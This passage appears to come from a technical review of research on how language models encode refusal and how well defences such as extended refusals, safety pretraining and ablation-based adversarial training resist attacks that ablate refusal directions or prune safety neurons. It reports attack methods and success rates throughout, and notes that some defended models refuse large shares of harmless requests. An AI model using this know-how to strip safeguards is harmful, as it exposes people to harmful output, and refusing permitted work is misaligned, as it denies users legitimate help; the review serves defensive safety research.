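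The comparison also covers only two amounts of added data, none and 500 examples, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the size of the added set fixed. Two amounts aren't enough to tell whether resistance keeps growing, levels off or reverses as more examples are added.

The kind of training may matter more than the amount, which would reconcile these results with the OLMo 2 checkpoints. Refusal became more resistant to ablation when supervised training on refusals continued, and less resistant when DPO and reinforcement learning followed SFT. This is only a hypothesis, because each observation comes from a single model.

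### What neural collapse predicts

Research on classifiers offers a theoretical reason to expect prolonged training to concentrate refusal. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as kinds of animal in photographs. Developers often continue training after the network classifies every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports that the last-layer activations then settle into a simple pattern called neural collapse. Activations from each class converge on that class's mean, and the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and separated by equal angles.

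*Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, tracks the first of these changes with two matrices,

Σw = average of (f − mₖ)(f − mₖ)ᵀ and Σb = average of (mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ,

where f is an activation, mₖ is the mean of its class and m is the overall mean. Σw measures the variation within classes and shrinks towards zero, while Σb measures the variation between them and doesn't. With two classes, the two means lie on opposite sides of m, so all the variation that survives lies along one line. With more classes, say one for answering and eleven for different kinds of refusal, the means can span up to eleven dimensions.

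If refusing and answering were two such classes, the stable rank would fall towards 1. Subtracting the harmless mean from a harmful prompt's activation leaves r + e, where r is the difference in means and e is the prompt's own deviation. Suppose r has length 3 and e has a variance of 1 along each of nine directions perpendicular to r. The squared singular values are then proportional to 9 for the direction of r and 1 for each of the other nine, so the stable rank is 18/9 = 2. Halving the deviations reduces each variance to 0.25 and the stable rank to 11.25/9 = 1.25, and removing them reduces the stable rank to 1.

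Complete collapse would also make ablation very effective. Every harmful prompt would produce μ and every harmless one ν. Because these differ only along r, removing the component along r would make them identical, and later layers would have nothing at that position to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The edited model would have to treat both alike, and might answer both or refuse both.

Refusal resembles this case in one respect. Harmful prompts whose refusals all begin with "I" share a target, like photographs with the same label, and the last layer needs to retain nothing else about them to predict that token. Harmless prompts have no common target because their answers begin in many ways, so the last layer has to distinguish between them, and "answer" isn't a class in the classifier's sense. Training differs too, since Meta made only two passes over the data in its early Llama 2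 experiment, whereas neural collapse appears when training continues well past zero errors.

The pattern is also weaker in the middle layers, where the most effective refusal directions in OLMo 2 were found, than in the deepest ones. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that exact collapse occurs in idealised models, while in real networks the variation within classes is usually smaller in the deepest layers than in the middle layers but does not reach zero.

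The measurements so far show concentration but little further collapse. The stable rank in OLMo 2 is low, but it changed little after SFT. In Jain and colleagues' synthetic experiments, concentration grew because unsafe activations stretched along one direction, whereas neural collapse would shrink the variation within the unsafe group. The theory gives a reason to doubt that repeating the same refusals will spread them over more directions, but it can't predict how close to a single direction they will get in a language model.

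### Weights that change and weights that matter

One way to look for spreading in the weights is to compare a model before and after training and count the weights that changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for many released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

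| Training | Model | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Several models | 85–94% |
| SFT on the model's own selected answers | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | about 9% |
| DPO after SFT | Tülu 3 8B | 18.6% |
| DPO after SFT | Tülu 3 70B | 4.8% |
| DPO without prior SFT on similar data | Zephyr 7B | over 92% |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.0% |

The two exceptions, the second and fifth rows, suggest that how many weights change depends more on the data than on the method. Few weights change when the training text is close to what the model would already write, and most change when it isn't. If this holds for safety training, teaching a model its first refusals will change many weights, and further training on the same kind of refusal will change few. The shrinking gradients described earlier are another reason to expect this.

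Training for more steps doesn't necessarily change many more weights. In a reinforcement learning run on mathematics, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of changed weights grew at first and then levelled off at about 20%. Only 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights changed over more than 20 times as many steps, although it is a different and much larger model. Separate runs also tend to change many of the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Another round of safety training might therefore change many of the same weights as an earlier round.

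None of these counts measures how many weights refusal depends on. Suppose a pretrained model has 100 weights that detect crime and 50 that write apologies. Safety training connects the two by changing a single weight, and it also changes 10,000 others that affect only the tone of ordinary answers. Refusal then depends on 151 weights, only one of which training changed. Deleting that weight ends refusal without harming other abilities, so the safety-critical set may contain only that weight.

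The same mismatch occurs in real models. SFT typically changes most of a model's weights, but deleting a few percent was enough to end most refusal in Llama 2. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a sparse change doesn't make the resulting model sparse. When they repeated DPO and let only the previously changed weights move, they got almost the same model, with every weight within 0.0001 of its value after the first run. The frozen weights therefore didn't need to change, but the model may still depend on them.

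The number format also affects the count of changed weights. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller shift can be lost when the weight is rounded. Many small shifts could have a combined effect during training and still not appear in the released file.

The rank of the changes can also be a misleading measure of how widely refusal is spread. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed only 18.6% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B, but the changes to its matrices averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A nearly full-rank change can still have a low stable rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of its size, so the result is compatible with refusal depending on a few strong directions.

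The location of weight changes also doesn't reliably show where refusal is located. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies fine-tuning attacks that use a small number of examples to remove refusal. When the attack dose doubled from 50 to 100, the bulk of the weight change moved to deeper layers in all four models tested, as measured by the depth below which 75% of its squared size lay. However, the depth at which refusal recovered in the study's tests stayed the same on average. The study varied the amount of harmful training, so it doesn't show whether more safety training spreads refusal.

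### Harmful output before and after alignment

Pruning avoids this problem because it tests which weights a behaviour needs. Orgad and colleagues used it to compare models before and after alignment, though they looked for the weights behind harmful answers rather than refusals. They deleted increasing numbers of these weights from each model, started its replies with harmful text and plotted the harmfulness of the answers against accuracy on general-knowledge questions. The weights behind harmful output are separable from those behind general ability if harmfulness falls steeply while accuracy stays high, and entangled with them if both fall together.

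In every model family tested, the aligned version showed more separability than the pretrained one. Orgad and colleagues call this change mechanistic compression, meaning that harmful output comes to depend on a smaller and more distinct set of weights. They also followed the 7B Olmo 3 model from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Up to and including SFT, deleting those weights reduced harmful answers mainly because the model refused more, and the effect largely disappeared when they also disabled refusal. From DPO onwards, deletion reduced harmful answers even with refusal disabled.

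Post-training clearly concentrated a safety-related behaviour in the weights here, but this isn't evidence that refusal itself becomes concentrated. In the experiments, models could lose either refusal or the ability to produce harmful answers while keeping the other. The two relied on largely separate sets of weights, which need not change in the same way.

The amount of safety training may not be the cause either. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of alignment from those of additional training. Instruction training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit alignment training, showed no separability once they disabled refusal. But the change in Olmo 3 came with DPO, which introduced a new objective as well as more training. DPO also made Olmo 3 slightly less safe on the external benchmarks described earlier,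 so harmful output can become more separable without the model refusing more.

The scoring data also differed between versions. Orgad and colleagues scored each aligned model on harmful answers it had written itself with refusal disabled. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so they gave those models the first ten tokens of an aligned model's answer to continue. These different texts could account for part of the difference between the curves. Drawing the same curves for refusal weights at every checkpoint of a single long safety-training run, with the same scoring texts each time, would show whether refusal becomes more or less concentrated as training continues.

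## Whether more varied safety data spreads refusal

Training on more refusals of the same kind is unlikely to make a model use new directions, according to Labunets's gradient argument, but training on more varied refusals might. In three experiments, researchers changed the content of the safety data and then tried to ablate refusal. In all three, some models trained on the changed data refused more often after ablation than models trained without the change. Only Labunets measured how many directions the refusal signal occupied, and only he kept the number of safety examples fixed.

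### Varying the opening words

For his chemistry experiment, Labunets paired the 40 questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in balanced numbers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the OLMo 2 Instruct model on each of the five datasets. By his lemma, the targets have stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. (Forty refusals don't divide evenly among 12 openings, so at least one opening occurs four times, and 40/4 = 10.)

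A model that refuses more often has more refusals to lose, so he compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 24 of the 40 questions (60%). Copies trained on more refusal openings had a higher stable rank of activations, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and a smaller refusal delta. This is much better evidence that varied refusals can spread the signal than his earlier test on the unchanged model, where different openings came with different prompts, because this time he kept the prompts the same and changed only the refusals.

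The comparison depends partly on where he matched the copies, because they needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60% and the effect of ablation changes quickly during training. The peak deltas described earlier don't depend on the matching point, and they also favour variety.

The effect might not carry over to a full-sized safety dataset. Labunets drew the openings from a list without regard to the question, so the model could learn which opening belongs to which question only by memorising the pairs. That is feasible with 40 questions, and it could raise the stable rank by giving each question its own features. With tens of thousands of refusals, memorising is harder, and the model does about as well as it can by giving every harmful prompt the same mixture of openings, such as 50% "I" and 50% "Sorry". A single activation vector can produce that mixture, so all harmful prompts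 could again share one activation, with a stable rank of 1. The activations would stay distinct only if the opening depended on the request, so that refusals about fraud started differently from refusals about weapons. This is an inference from the form of the loss, and testing it would require repeating the experiment with many more questions.

The experiment also covers only one small model and harmless questions. Labunets trained on one example at a time to imitate how rarely safety examples appear in a large mixed dataset. But real batches also contain ordinary examples, whose gradients could change the result. He estimated each refusal direction from the same questions he tested it on. This favours the attacker, so the smaller deltas can't be due to a direction that failed to transfer to new prompts.

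Labunets did not study the removal of several directions. This is a serious gap, because a higher stable rank suggests that an attacker would have to remove more directions, not that removal would fail. In Winninger's tests on an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B, removing one direction found by clustering produced 62% compliance, and removing three produced 74%. If removing three or four directions was also enough to stop the model with 16 openings from refusing, variety would have made the attack only slightly harder. Labunets thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

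### Explaining before refusing

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal. Asked for help with phishing, an ordinary chat model begins with words like "I cannot provide". Their extended refusal first explains in neutral terms what email spoofing is, then declines, and then gives ethical reasons. The new part is the overview, which makes the opening depend on the topic. Kim and Kim found that most refusals in the safety dataset they used already continue with an explanation.

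Abu Shairah and colleagues had GPT-4o write extended refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers, and fine-tuned three chat models on these 10,000 examples. They then re-estimated candidate refusal directions in each model and removed the one that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent. The table shows how often the models refused 550 harmful questions, and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

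| Model | Refusal | Refusal after ablation | MMLU | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
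| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on extended refusals lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablation then lowered the Llama model's score by another 4.6 points and the smaller Qwen model's by 5.2. The smaller Qwen model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal had become more intertwined with general ability, so that removing one damages the other. The 3B Qwen model doesn't fit this account well. Ablation lowered its score by only 0.5 points, a smaller drop than in the original version, and the model still refused 90.9% of the questions.

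In this test, a refusal is any answer that another language model judged safe, which can include gibberish. After ablation, 10.9% of the Llama model's answers were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of them as refusals, 81.8% of the answers were both coherent and safe. The same calculation gives 89.6% for the 3B Qwen model and 92.9% for the 1.5B one, so incoherent answers explain little of the result.

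Excessive refusal is harder to rule out, because Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. In *INSEP*, a comparison of defences against ablation, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a defended Llama 3.2 1B that gave almost no harmful answers but refused 86% of harmless prompts. Refusal that extreme is less likely here because the training data includes ordinary instructions. A smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests could still make the estimated direction less accurate, as it may have done in the chemistry runs.

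### Whether extended refusals use more directions

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. They inferred this mainly from the models' resistance to ablation. The only geometric quantity they measured was the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced this distance by 26% to 38% in the original models but by only 10% to 18% in the models trained on extended refusals. They argue that the remaining distance explains why those models still refused.

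The distance between two averages can't show how many directions carry the difference. Suppose harmful prompts always produce (3, 4) and harmless ones always produce (0, 0). The distance is 5, and the whole difference lies along one line. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4) and reduces the distance by only 20%, while removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) reduces it to zero. A small reduction can therefore mean either that the signal is spread over several directions or that it lies along one direction and the edit removed a different one.

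The distances for Llama 2 also fit the explanation badly. After ablation, the averages were farther apart in the original model (83.3) than in the model trained on extended refusals (61.0), yet the original model refused 20.7% of the questions and the other refused 92.7%. Fine-tuning may have changed the scale of the activations, so the two distances aren't strictly comparable. Still, the original model lost most of its refusals while keeping about three quarters of the distance between its averages.

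Timing could explain the resistance instead. When an answer opens with a refusal, whatever triggers the refusal has to be in place by the end of the prompt, where attackers usually estimate the refusal direction. An extended refusal opens with a neutral overview, as an answer to a harmless question might, so the trigger may not be needed until later. The estimated direction could then miss the trigger, even if refusal still depends on a single direction. *Fool's Gold* (2026) and Brugere and colleagues both describe extended refusals as spreading refusal over token positions, a more modest claim than saying they spread it over directions. Measuring the stable rank at later positions in the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

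Spreading refusal over positions isn't always enough to resist ablation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) mainly studies training with refusal disabled, but it also tests a version of Llama 3 8B trained without disabling refusal. Attacks that start the reply with harmful text succeeded only 3.0% of the time against this version, so it could refuse after a harmful opening. Ablating the refusal direction succeeded 77.7% of the time, so late refusal still depended largely on the same direction as early refusal. Extended refusals might do better because they also take the refusal out of the opening, but no experiment has compared them with refusals after harmful openings in the same model.

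### Changing the pretraining data

Developers can also add safety data during pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, released by the Safety Pretraining project. One was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that classifiers had rated safe. Three more were trained on the safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material. Of these three, one had no further additions, one added tags marking harmful content, and one added dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The sixth combined all of these ingredients.

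Agnihotri and colleagues ablated one direction in each version, then gave the original and ablated models the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The sixth version lost the fewest refusals of harmful prompts. The versions with tags or with refusal dialogues also lost fairly few. The version with only rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but answered many of them afterwards, so a high refusal rate in ordinary use did not indicate resistance to ablation.

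The paper concludes that interventions based only on refusals are the most fragile. None of the six versions tests this, because the refusal dialogues appear only in versions that also had filtered and rewritten text. Adding them there made refusal harder to remove. The closest thing to a refusal-only model is the ordinary SmolLM2 chat model, which lost many of its refusals, but its pretraining was also different. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for combining refusals with other safety data than for the claim that refusals are weak on their own.

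Fifty harmful prompts are enough to detect a collapse but not to rank the better versions. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points if a model refuses half of the prompts and about 8 if it refuses 90%. The margin for the difference between two models can be close to 20 points, although using the same prompts for both narrows it somewhat. Agnihotri and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost. Their use of GPT-5 as the judge is a smaller concern, since its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on ten of the prompts.

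The way Agnihotri and colleagues estimated the refusal direction is a larger concern. According to their description, they subtracted each group's own mean from its activations and took the direction along which the combined results varied most. Suppose harmful prompts produce (5, 1) and (5, −1), and harmless ones (0, 1) and (0, −1). After the subtraction, both groups consist of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the method picks the second coordinate. Ablating it leaves the difference between the groups, which is entirely in the first coordinate, unchanged. The edit did reduce refusal in several models, so it must have removed something relevant in those. But a version could have kept refusing because the edit missed its refusal direction rather than because its safety signal was spread out. The study did not measure the spread directly.

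The same doubt applies to their result for Qwen3 14B, one of four ordinary chat models included for comparison. Ablation reduced refusal in GLM-4 9B and even more in Llama 3.3 70B, but Qwen3 14B showed no loss. With only 50 prompts, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Winninger also found that removing one direction has little effect on this model. Yet Brugere and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack by other means. They used five methods, four of which edit the weights, and combined safety and answer quality into a score from 0 to 1. Without any added defence, Qwen3 14B scored 0.34, lower than Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.47. If its answers were of normal quality, the low score means that several attacks worked well. Its resistance is probably specific to certain removal methods, and there is no evidence that varied safety data caused it.

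### Variety or amount

Labunets gave every copy of his model 40 refusals, so differences in the number of examples can't explain his result. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared the original chat models with versions fine-tuned on 4,289 additional refusals of a new kind. The additional training alone may have produced some of the effect, as it may have in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model. A third set of models, fine-tuned on short refusals to the same 4,289 prompts, would separate the effect of the format from that of the extra training.

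The pretraining versions are hard to compare for a similar reason. Their file names suggest that each model was trained on 600 billion tokens, so the total amount of text was probably equal, but the amount of safety-related text was not. The version with all the ingredients also has a later version label in its file name than the other five, so its final training may differ too. Agnihotri and colleagues leave the amount and placement of refusal training to future work.

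The experiment that best isolates the effect of variety is also the smallest, and the study with the most impressive resistance changed both the amount and the variety of the data. It is reasonable to expect some benefit from varied refusals, but the size of that benefit in a large model is unknown.

Stronger removal methods could reduce it further. In their survey of earlier evaluations, Brugere and colleagues list only one ablation attack tested against extended refusals, with no competing defences and no repeated training runs. Their own comparison of seven defences doesn't include extended refusals. A result against one attack can be misleading. For example, when they protected Qwen 2.5 7B with a defence against harmful fine-tuning, its harm score was 0.17 after the affine edit, 0.43 after ordinary ablation and 0.77 after an attack that also optimised where and how strongly to edit. *Is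 Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) says that most defences are aimed at attacks that estimate a single direction.

A single direction might still be enough to control refusal if different refusals share a component, as Joad and colleagues found in models that already refused in many ways. Varied training would then have to change more than the wording and style of refusals. None of the three experiments checked whether a shared component remained, and no independent group appears to have repeated any of them.

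## Training a model to refuse while its refusal mechanism is disabled

Training on more varied refusals may lead a model to use more directions, but does not require it to. Researchers can encourage this more strongly by disabling the existing refusal mechanism during training and penalising the model whenever it fails to refuse. The model can then reduce its loss only by finding another way to refuse. Two research teams have done this by ablating the refusal direction, and a third by switching off safety-critical neurons. All three report that attacks on the mechanism became much less successful, but this can happen without refusal spreading over more directions.

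### Spreading, relocating and hiding

Suppose a model refuses if any of three coordinates of its residual stream reaches 1. Before training, harmful prompts produce (3, 0, 0) and harmless ones produce (0, 0, 0). Training with the first coordinate ablated teaches the model to write to the second as well, so harmful prompts now produce (3, 3, 0). Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 3, 0), and the model still refuses. But estimating the refusal direction again in the trained model gives (0.71, 0.71, 0), and ablating that direction leaves (0, 0, 0), so the model no longer refuses. In this case, called relocation, more weights contribute to refusal, but it still depends on one direction, which has moved.

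If half of the harmful prompts produced (3, 3, 0) and the other half (3, 0, 3), ablating the new difference in means would leave 1.5 in either the second or the third coordinate. The model would still refuse, so an attacker would have to remove two directions. Refusal spreads in this way only if harmful prompts differ in how they activate the extra coordinates.

Refusal can also be hidden, meaning that it stays on one direction that the usual estimate misses. Suppose harmful prompts produce 3 or −3 in the first coordinate, equally often, and the model refuses if the absolute value reaches 1. The average on harmful prompts is zero, the same as on harmless ones, so the difference in means misses this direction. Ablating the first coordinate would still end refusal.

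Ablating different directions in the trained model can tell these outcomes apart.

| Outcome | Original direction | Re-estimated direction | Best single direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated | Still refuses | Stops refusing | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| Hidden | Varies | Still refuses | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| Spread | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses | Stops refusing |

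The best single direction is the one a thorough search would find by testing each candidate's effect on refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning changes refusal, separates the first two measurements. Its anchored analysis tracks the trained model's activations relative to the original refusal directions, and its comparative analysis re-estimates the directions with the same procedure. The anchored analysis alone can't show whether refusal has spread to more directions or moved to different ones.

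### Ablating the refusal direction during training

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak attack, from optimised suffixes to templates written by people, reduced the component of harmful prompts' activations along the refusal direction. When they reset that component to its usual level for harmful prompts, the attacks largely stopped working.

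This suggested a cheap form of adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well under the worst disturbance that an attacker could cause. Such training looks for the weights θ that achieve

max over θ of the average of [min over δ of z(h + δ)],

where h is the activation on a harmful prompt, δ is the disturbance, and z measures how strongly the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Finding the worst δ usually takes many extra computations for each example. Yu and colleagues ablate the refusal direction instead.

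To check that this approximates the worst case, they ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length by their effect on z. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst. This is weak evidence, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so a direction can easily do more damage than all 99 and still be far from the worst possible.

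The training loss has three parts:

L = −½ log π(refusal | harmful prompt, direction ablated) − ½ log π(refusal | harmful prompt) − log π(answer | harmless prompt).

The model therefore has to refuse harmful prompts both with and without the direction, while training on ordinary answers leaves the direction intact. Because the direction can move during training, Yu and colleagues re-estimate it every four steps. In principle, this discourages training from simply moving refusal to a new direction, since the next estimate should locate that direction so it can be removed too.

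They trained three chat models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 harmless requests that look dangerous. As a control, they trained the same models on the same data without ablation. The table shows how often ablation produced harmful answers after training.

| Model | Original | Trained without ablation | Trained with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
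| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In the control, adding thousands of ordinary refusals made ablation less successful in all three models, but the effect ranged from 2.5 points in Llama to almost 49 in Gemma. Ablation during training accounts for most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral. In preliminary tests, training for more than one pass over the data raised the average success rate of attacks, which Yu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

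General ability changed little, with MMLU scores moving by less than one point. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests that the models answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6% in Llama and fell from 89.2% to 88.7% in Gemma. It fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral, the same drop as in the control. The method needed about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on an input) than ordinary fine-tuning, but no extra backward passes, which compute gradients.

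Yu and colleagues don't say whether they re-estimated the refusal direction in the trained models before the final test. If they used the original direction, a shift of refusal to a different direction could explain part of the result. Their examples also suggest that training changed when the model refuses. Under ablation, the trained Llama model still opened in a friendly tone, as if about to help, and then declined. Some of the new mechanism may therefore act after the position where they estimated the direction, as may also happen with extended refusals.

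Some adversarial suffixes still worked after this training by pushing the model into Italian or slang, which were rare in the prompts that Yu and colleagues used to estimate the refusal direction. They recommend using more varied prompts.

### Ablating it at random

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues estimate the refusal direction once, in the original model, and keep it fixed. During training, they decide at random where to remove it:

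h′ = h − q m r(rᵀh).

Here q is drawn once for each layer and m once for each token position within the layer, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, the ablation therefore affects each activation about a quarter of the time. In part of the training, the model also has to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The data consist of 2,000 harmful requests with refusals, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests that look dangerous.

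Xie and colleagues tested the trained models with both the original direction and a re-estimated one. The table shows the success of each ablation in Llama 3 8B and the share of 200 harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refused.

| p during training | Success, original direction | Success, re-estimated direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
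| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model has mostly relocated refusal. Someone who tested only the original direction would conclude that the training had worked, but ablating the new direction is almost as effective as it was without any ablation during training. At p = 0.5, both attacks fail. A change this abrupt would be more convincing with repeated training runs, which the paper doesn't report. (Its main comparison gives 0.2% instead of 3.3% for the re-estimated direction at p = 0.5.)

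Relocation can't explain the result at p = 0.5, and hiding is a less likely explanation because Xie and colleagues used more than one estimator. They also ablated directions found by three other methods, two based on refusal cones and one on the boundary of a classifier. These attacks succeeded 90.6%, 46.8% and 66.9% of the time on the original model, but at most 1.3% of the time on the trained one. However, each attack removed only one direction, and they didn't measure the stable rank, so refusal could still depend on as few as two directions.

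The results varied between models. In Gemma 7B, ablating the re-estimated direction succeeded 78.9% of the time before training and never afterwards. In Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 90.4% of the time before training and 36.9% afterwards. Ablating Llama 2's original direction no longer worked at all after training, so some of that model's apparent resistance came from refusal moving to a different direction. For Mistral 7B, the only reported ablation test used a direction taken from a version of the model trained on refusals without ablation.

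Ordinary safety training can also relocate refusal, as it did in Llama 2. After training on refusals without ablation, ablating the original direction succeeded only 20.7% of the time, but ablating the re-estimated one succeeded 73.3% of the time. The same training reduced the success rate of ablating the re-estimated direction from 92.5% to 83.5% in Llama 3 and from 78.9% to 77.5% in Gemma. Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect of ordinary refusals in Gemma, but they used more data and different tests, so it's hard to say how much protection the extra refusals gave.

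Refusing late in an answer and refusing without the usual refusal direction were separate skills. Training Llama 3 with ablation but without harmful openings made ablation attacks fail completely, but attacks that started the answer with harmful text succeeded 83.7% of the time. Training with harmful openings but without ablation had the opposite effect, as described earlier.

Xie and colleagues also tried two features of the earlier method, and both failed. When they ablated a different direction at each layer, attacks using the re-estimated direction still succeeded 77.4% of the time. When they updated the direction during training, the attacks succeeded 75.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues report 10.4% for the same base model. Xie and colleagues found the updated directions unstable. But the model from this second run also gave harmful answers after 76.2% of harmful openings, while training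 without any ablation cut this rate to 3.0%. Something else may have gone wrong in the run, so it is weak evidence against the earlier method.

The main drawbacks are lower conversation quality and excessive refusal. MMLU scores changed by less than one point in all four models. Conversation scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points on a ten-point scale, but training on refusals without ablation lowered them by similar amounts. The trained models refused between 8.5% and 30.5% of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests. In a later test by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, the trained Llama 3 model refused 48% of 100 such requests, compared with 5% for the original. But excessive refusal alone doesn't explain why the trained models resist ablation. Llama 3 trained on refusals without ablation or harmful openings refused 39.5% of the harmless requests in Xie and colleagues' test, yet ablation still succeeded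 83.5% of the time.

### Switching off safety neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko apply the idea to weights. They first rank a model's safety-critical neurons by comparing activations on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Their method, Addition by Subtraction, then has four steps:

1. Freeze the safety-critical neurons, so that training cannot change them.
2. Switch off the most important fifth and train the remaining network with DPO to prefer refusals to harmful answers.
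3. Switch off another fifth every 200 training steps, until none of the original safety neurons is active.
4. Switch all of them back on after training.

The last step restores the model's original safety neurons alongside whatever it learned without them. If either mechanism can produce refusal on its own, an attacker has to disable both. Switching the neurons off gradually also keeps the model from having to relearn refusal from almost nothing.

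Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained four models on 1,000 preference pairs for safety and 1,000 harmless examples. They then ranked the neurons again in each trained model and deleted the new top 1% in each of five rounds. The score in the table measures how specific and useful the answers to 313 harmful requests were, from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one. For pruning, it uses the most harmful answer to each request across the five rounds. The last two columns show a transfer test that ablated one refusal direction, although the training had never targeted directions.

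| Model | Pruning, original | Pruning, trained | Three times as many neurons pruned, trained | Ablation, original | Ablation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

They ranked the neurons again, so the low scores can't be explained only by refusal moving to other neurons that the same ranking method would find. A second pruning method, which finds neurons differently, gave similar results in Gemma (0.50 before training and 0.05 after) and Llama 3 (0.84 and 0.03). In Qwen, the score fell only from 0.89 to 0.44. The first method's score of 0.13 therefore understates how vulnerable the trained Qwen model is to pruning, and that method may miss some of the model's safety neurons.

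The test with three times as many neurons is less conclusive than it looks. A model that has lost 15% of its neurons may stop refusing but give answers too poor to count as harmful, and the score does not distinguish those answers from refusals. In the untrained Llama 3.2 model, the average score was 0.35 in the fifth round alone, less than half the best-of-all-rounds score of 0.74. This suggests that heavy pruning may damage answers even without any defence. Reporting residual refusal and general ability after the additional rounds would show how much of the protection came from refusal.

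Protection also transferred between attacks, which is stronger evidence that these models gained another way to refuse. Training without the safety neurons protected against directional ablation too. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison, Xie and colleagues' method, which ablates a direction during training, also protected Llama 3 against pruning. It lowered the scores for the two pruning attacks from 0.81 to 0.25 and from 0.84 to 0.06. If training had only made the safety neurons harder for one ranking method to find, the model would be unlikely to resist ablation.

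Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained several versions of Gemma 2 2B to find out which part of their method mattered. The table shows the scores after the original pruning attack.

| Training | Score after pruning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Preference training with no neurons switched off | 0.52 |
| Random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| All safety neurons switched off from the start | 0.38 |
| Full method, one pass over the data | 0.45 |
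| Full method, two passes (the default) | 0.23 |
| Full method, four passes | 0.32 |

Ordinary preference training accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and most of the rest depends on switching off the right neurons. In the last three rows, a second pass nearly halved the score, but doubling the training again made the model easier to attack. These results come from one small model, and differences of this size could be partly due to chance, but Yu and colleagues also found that training for longer than their chosen schedule was harmful.

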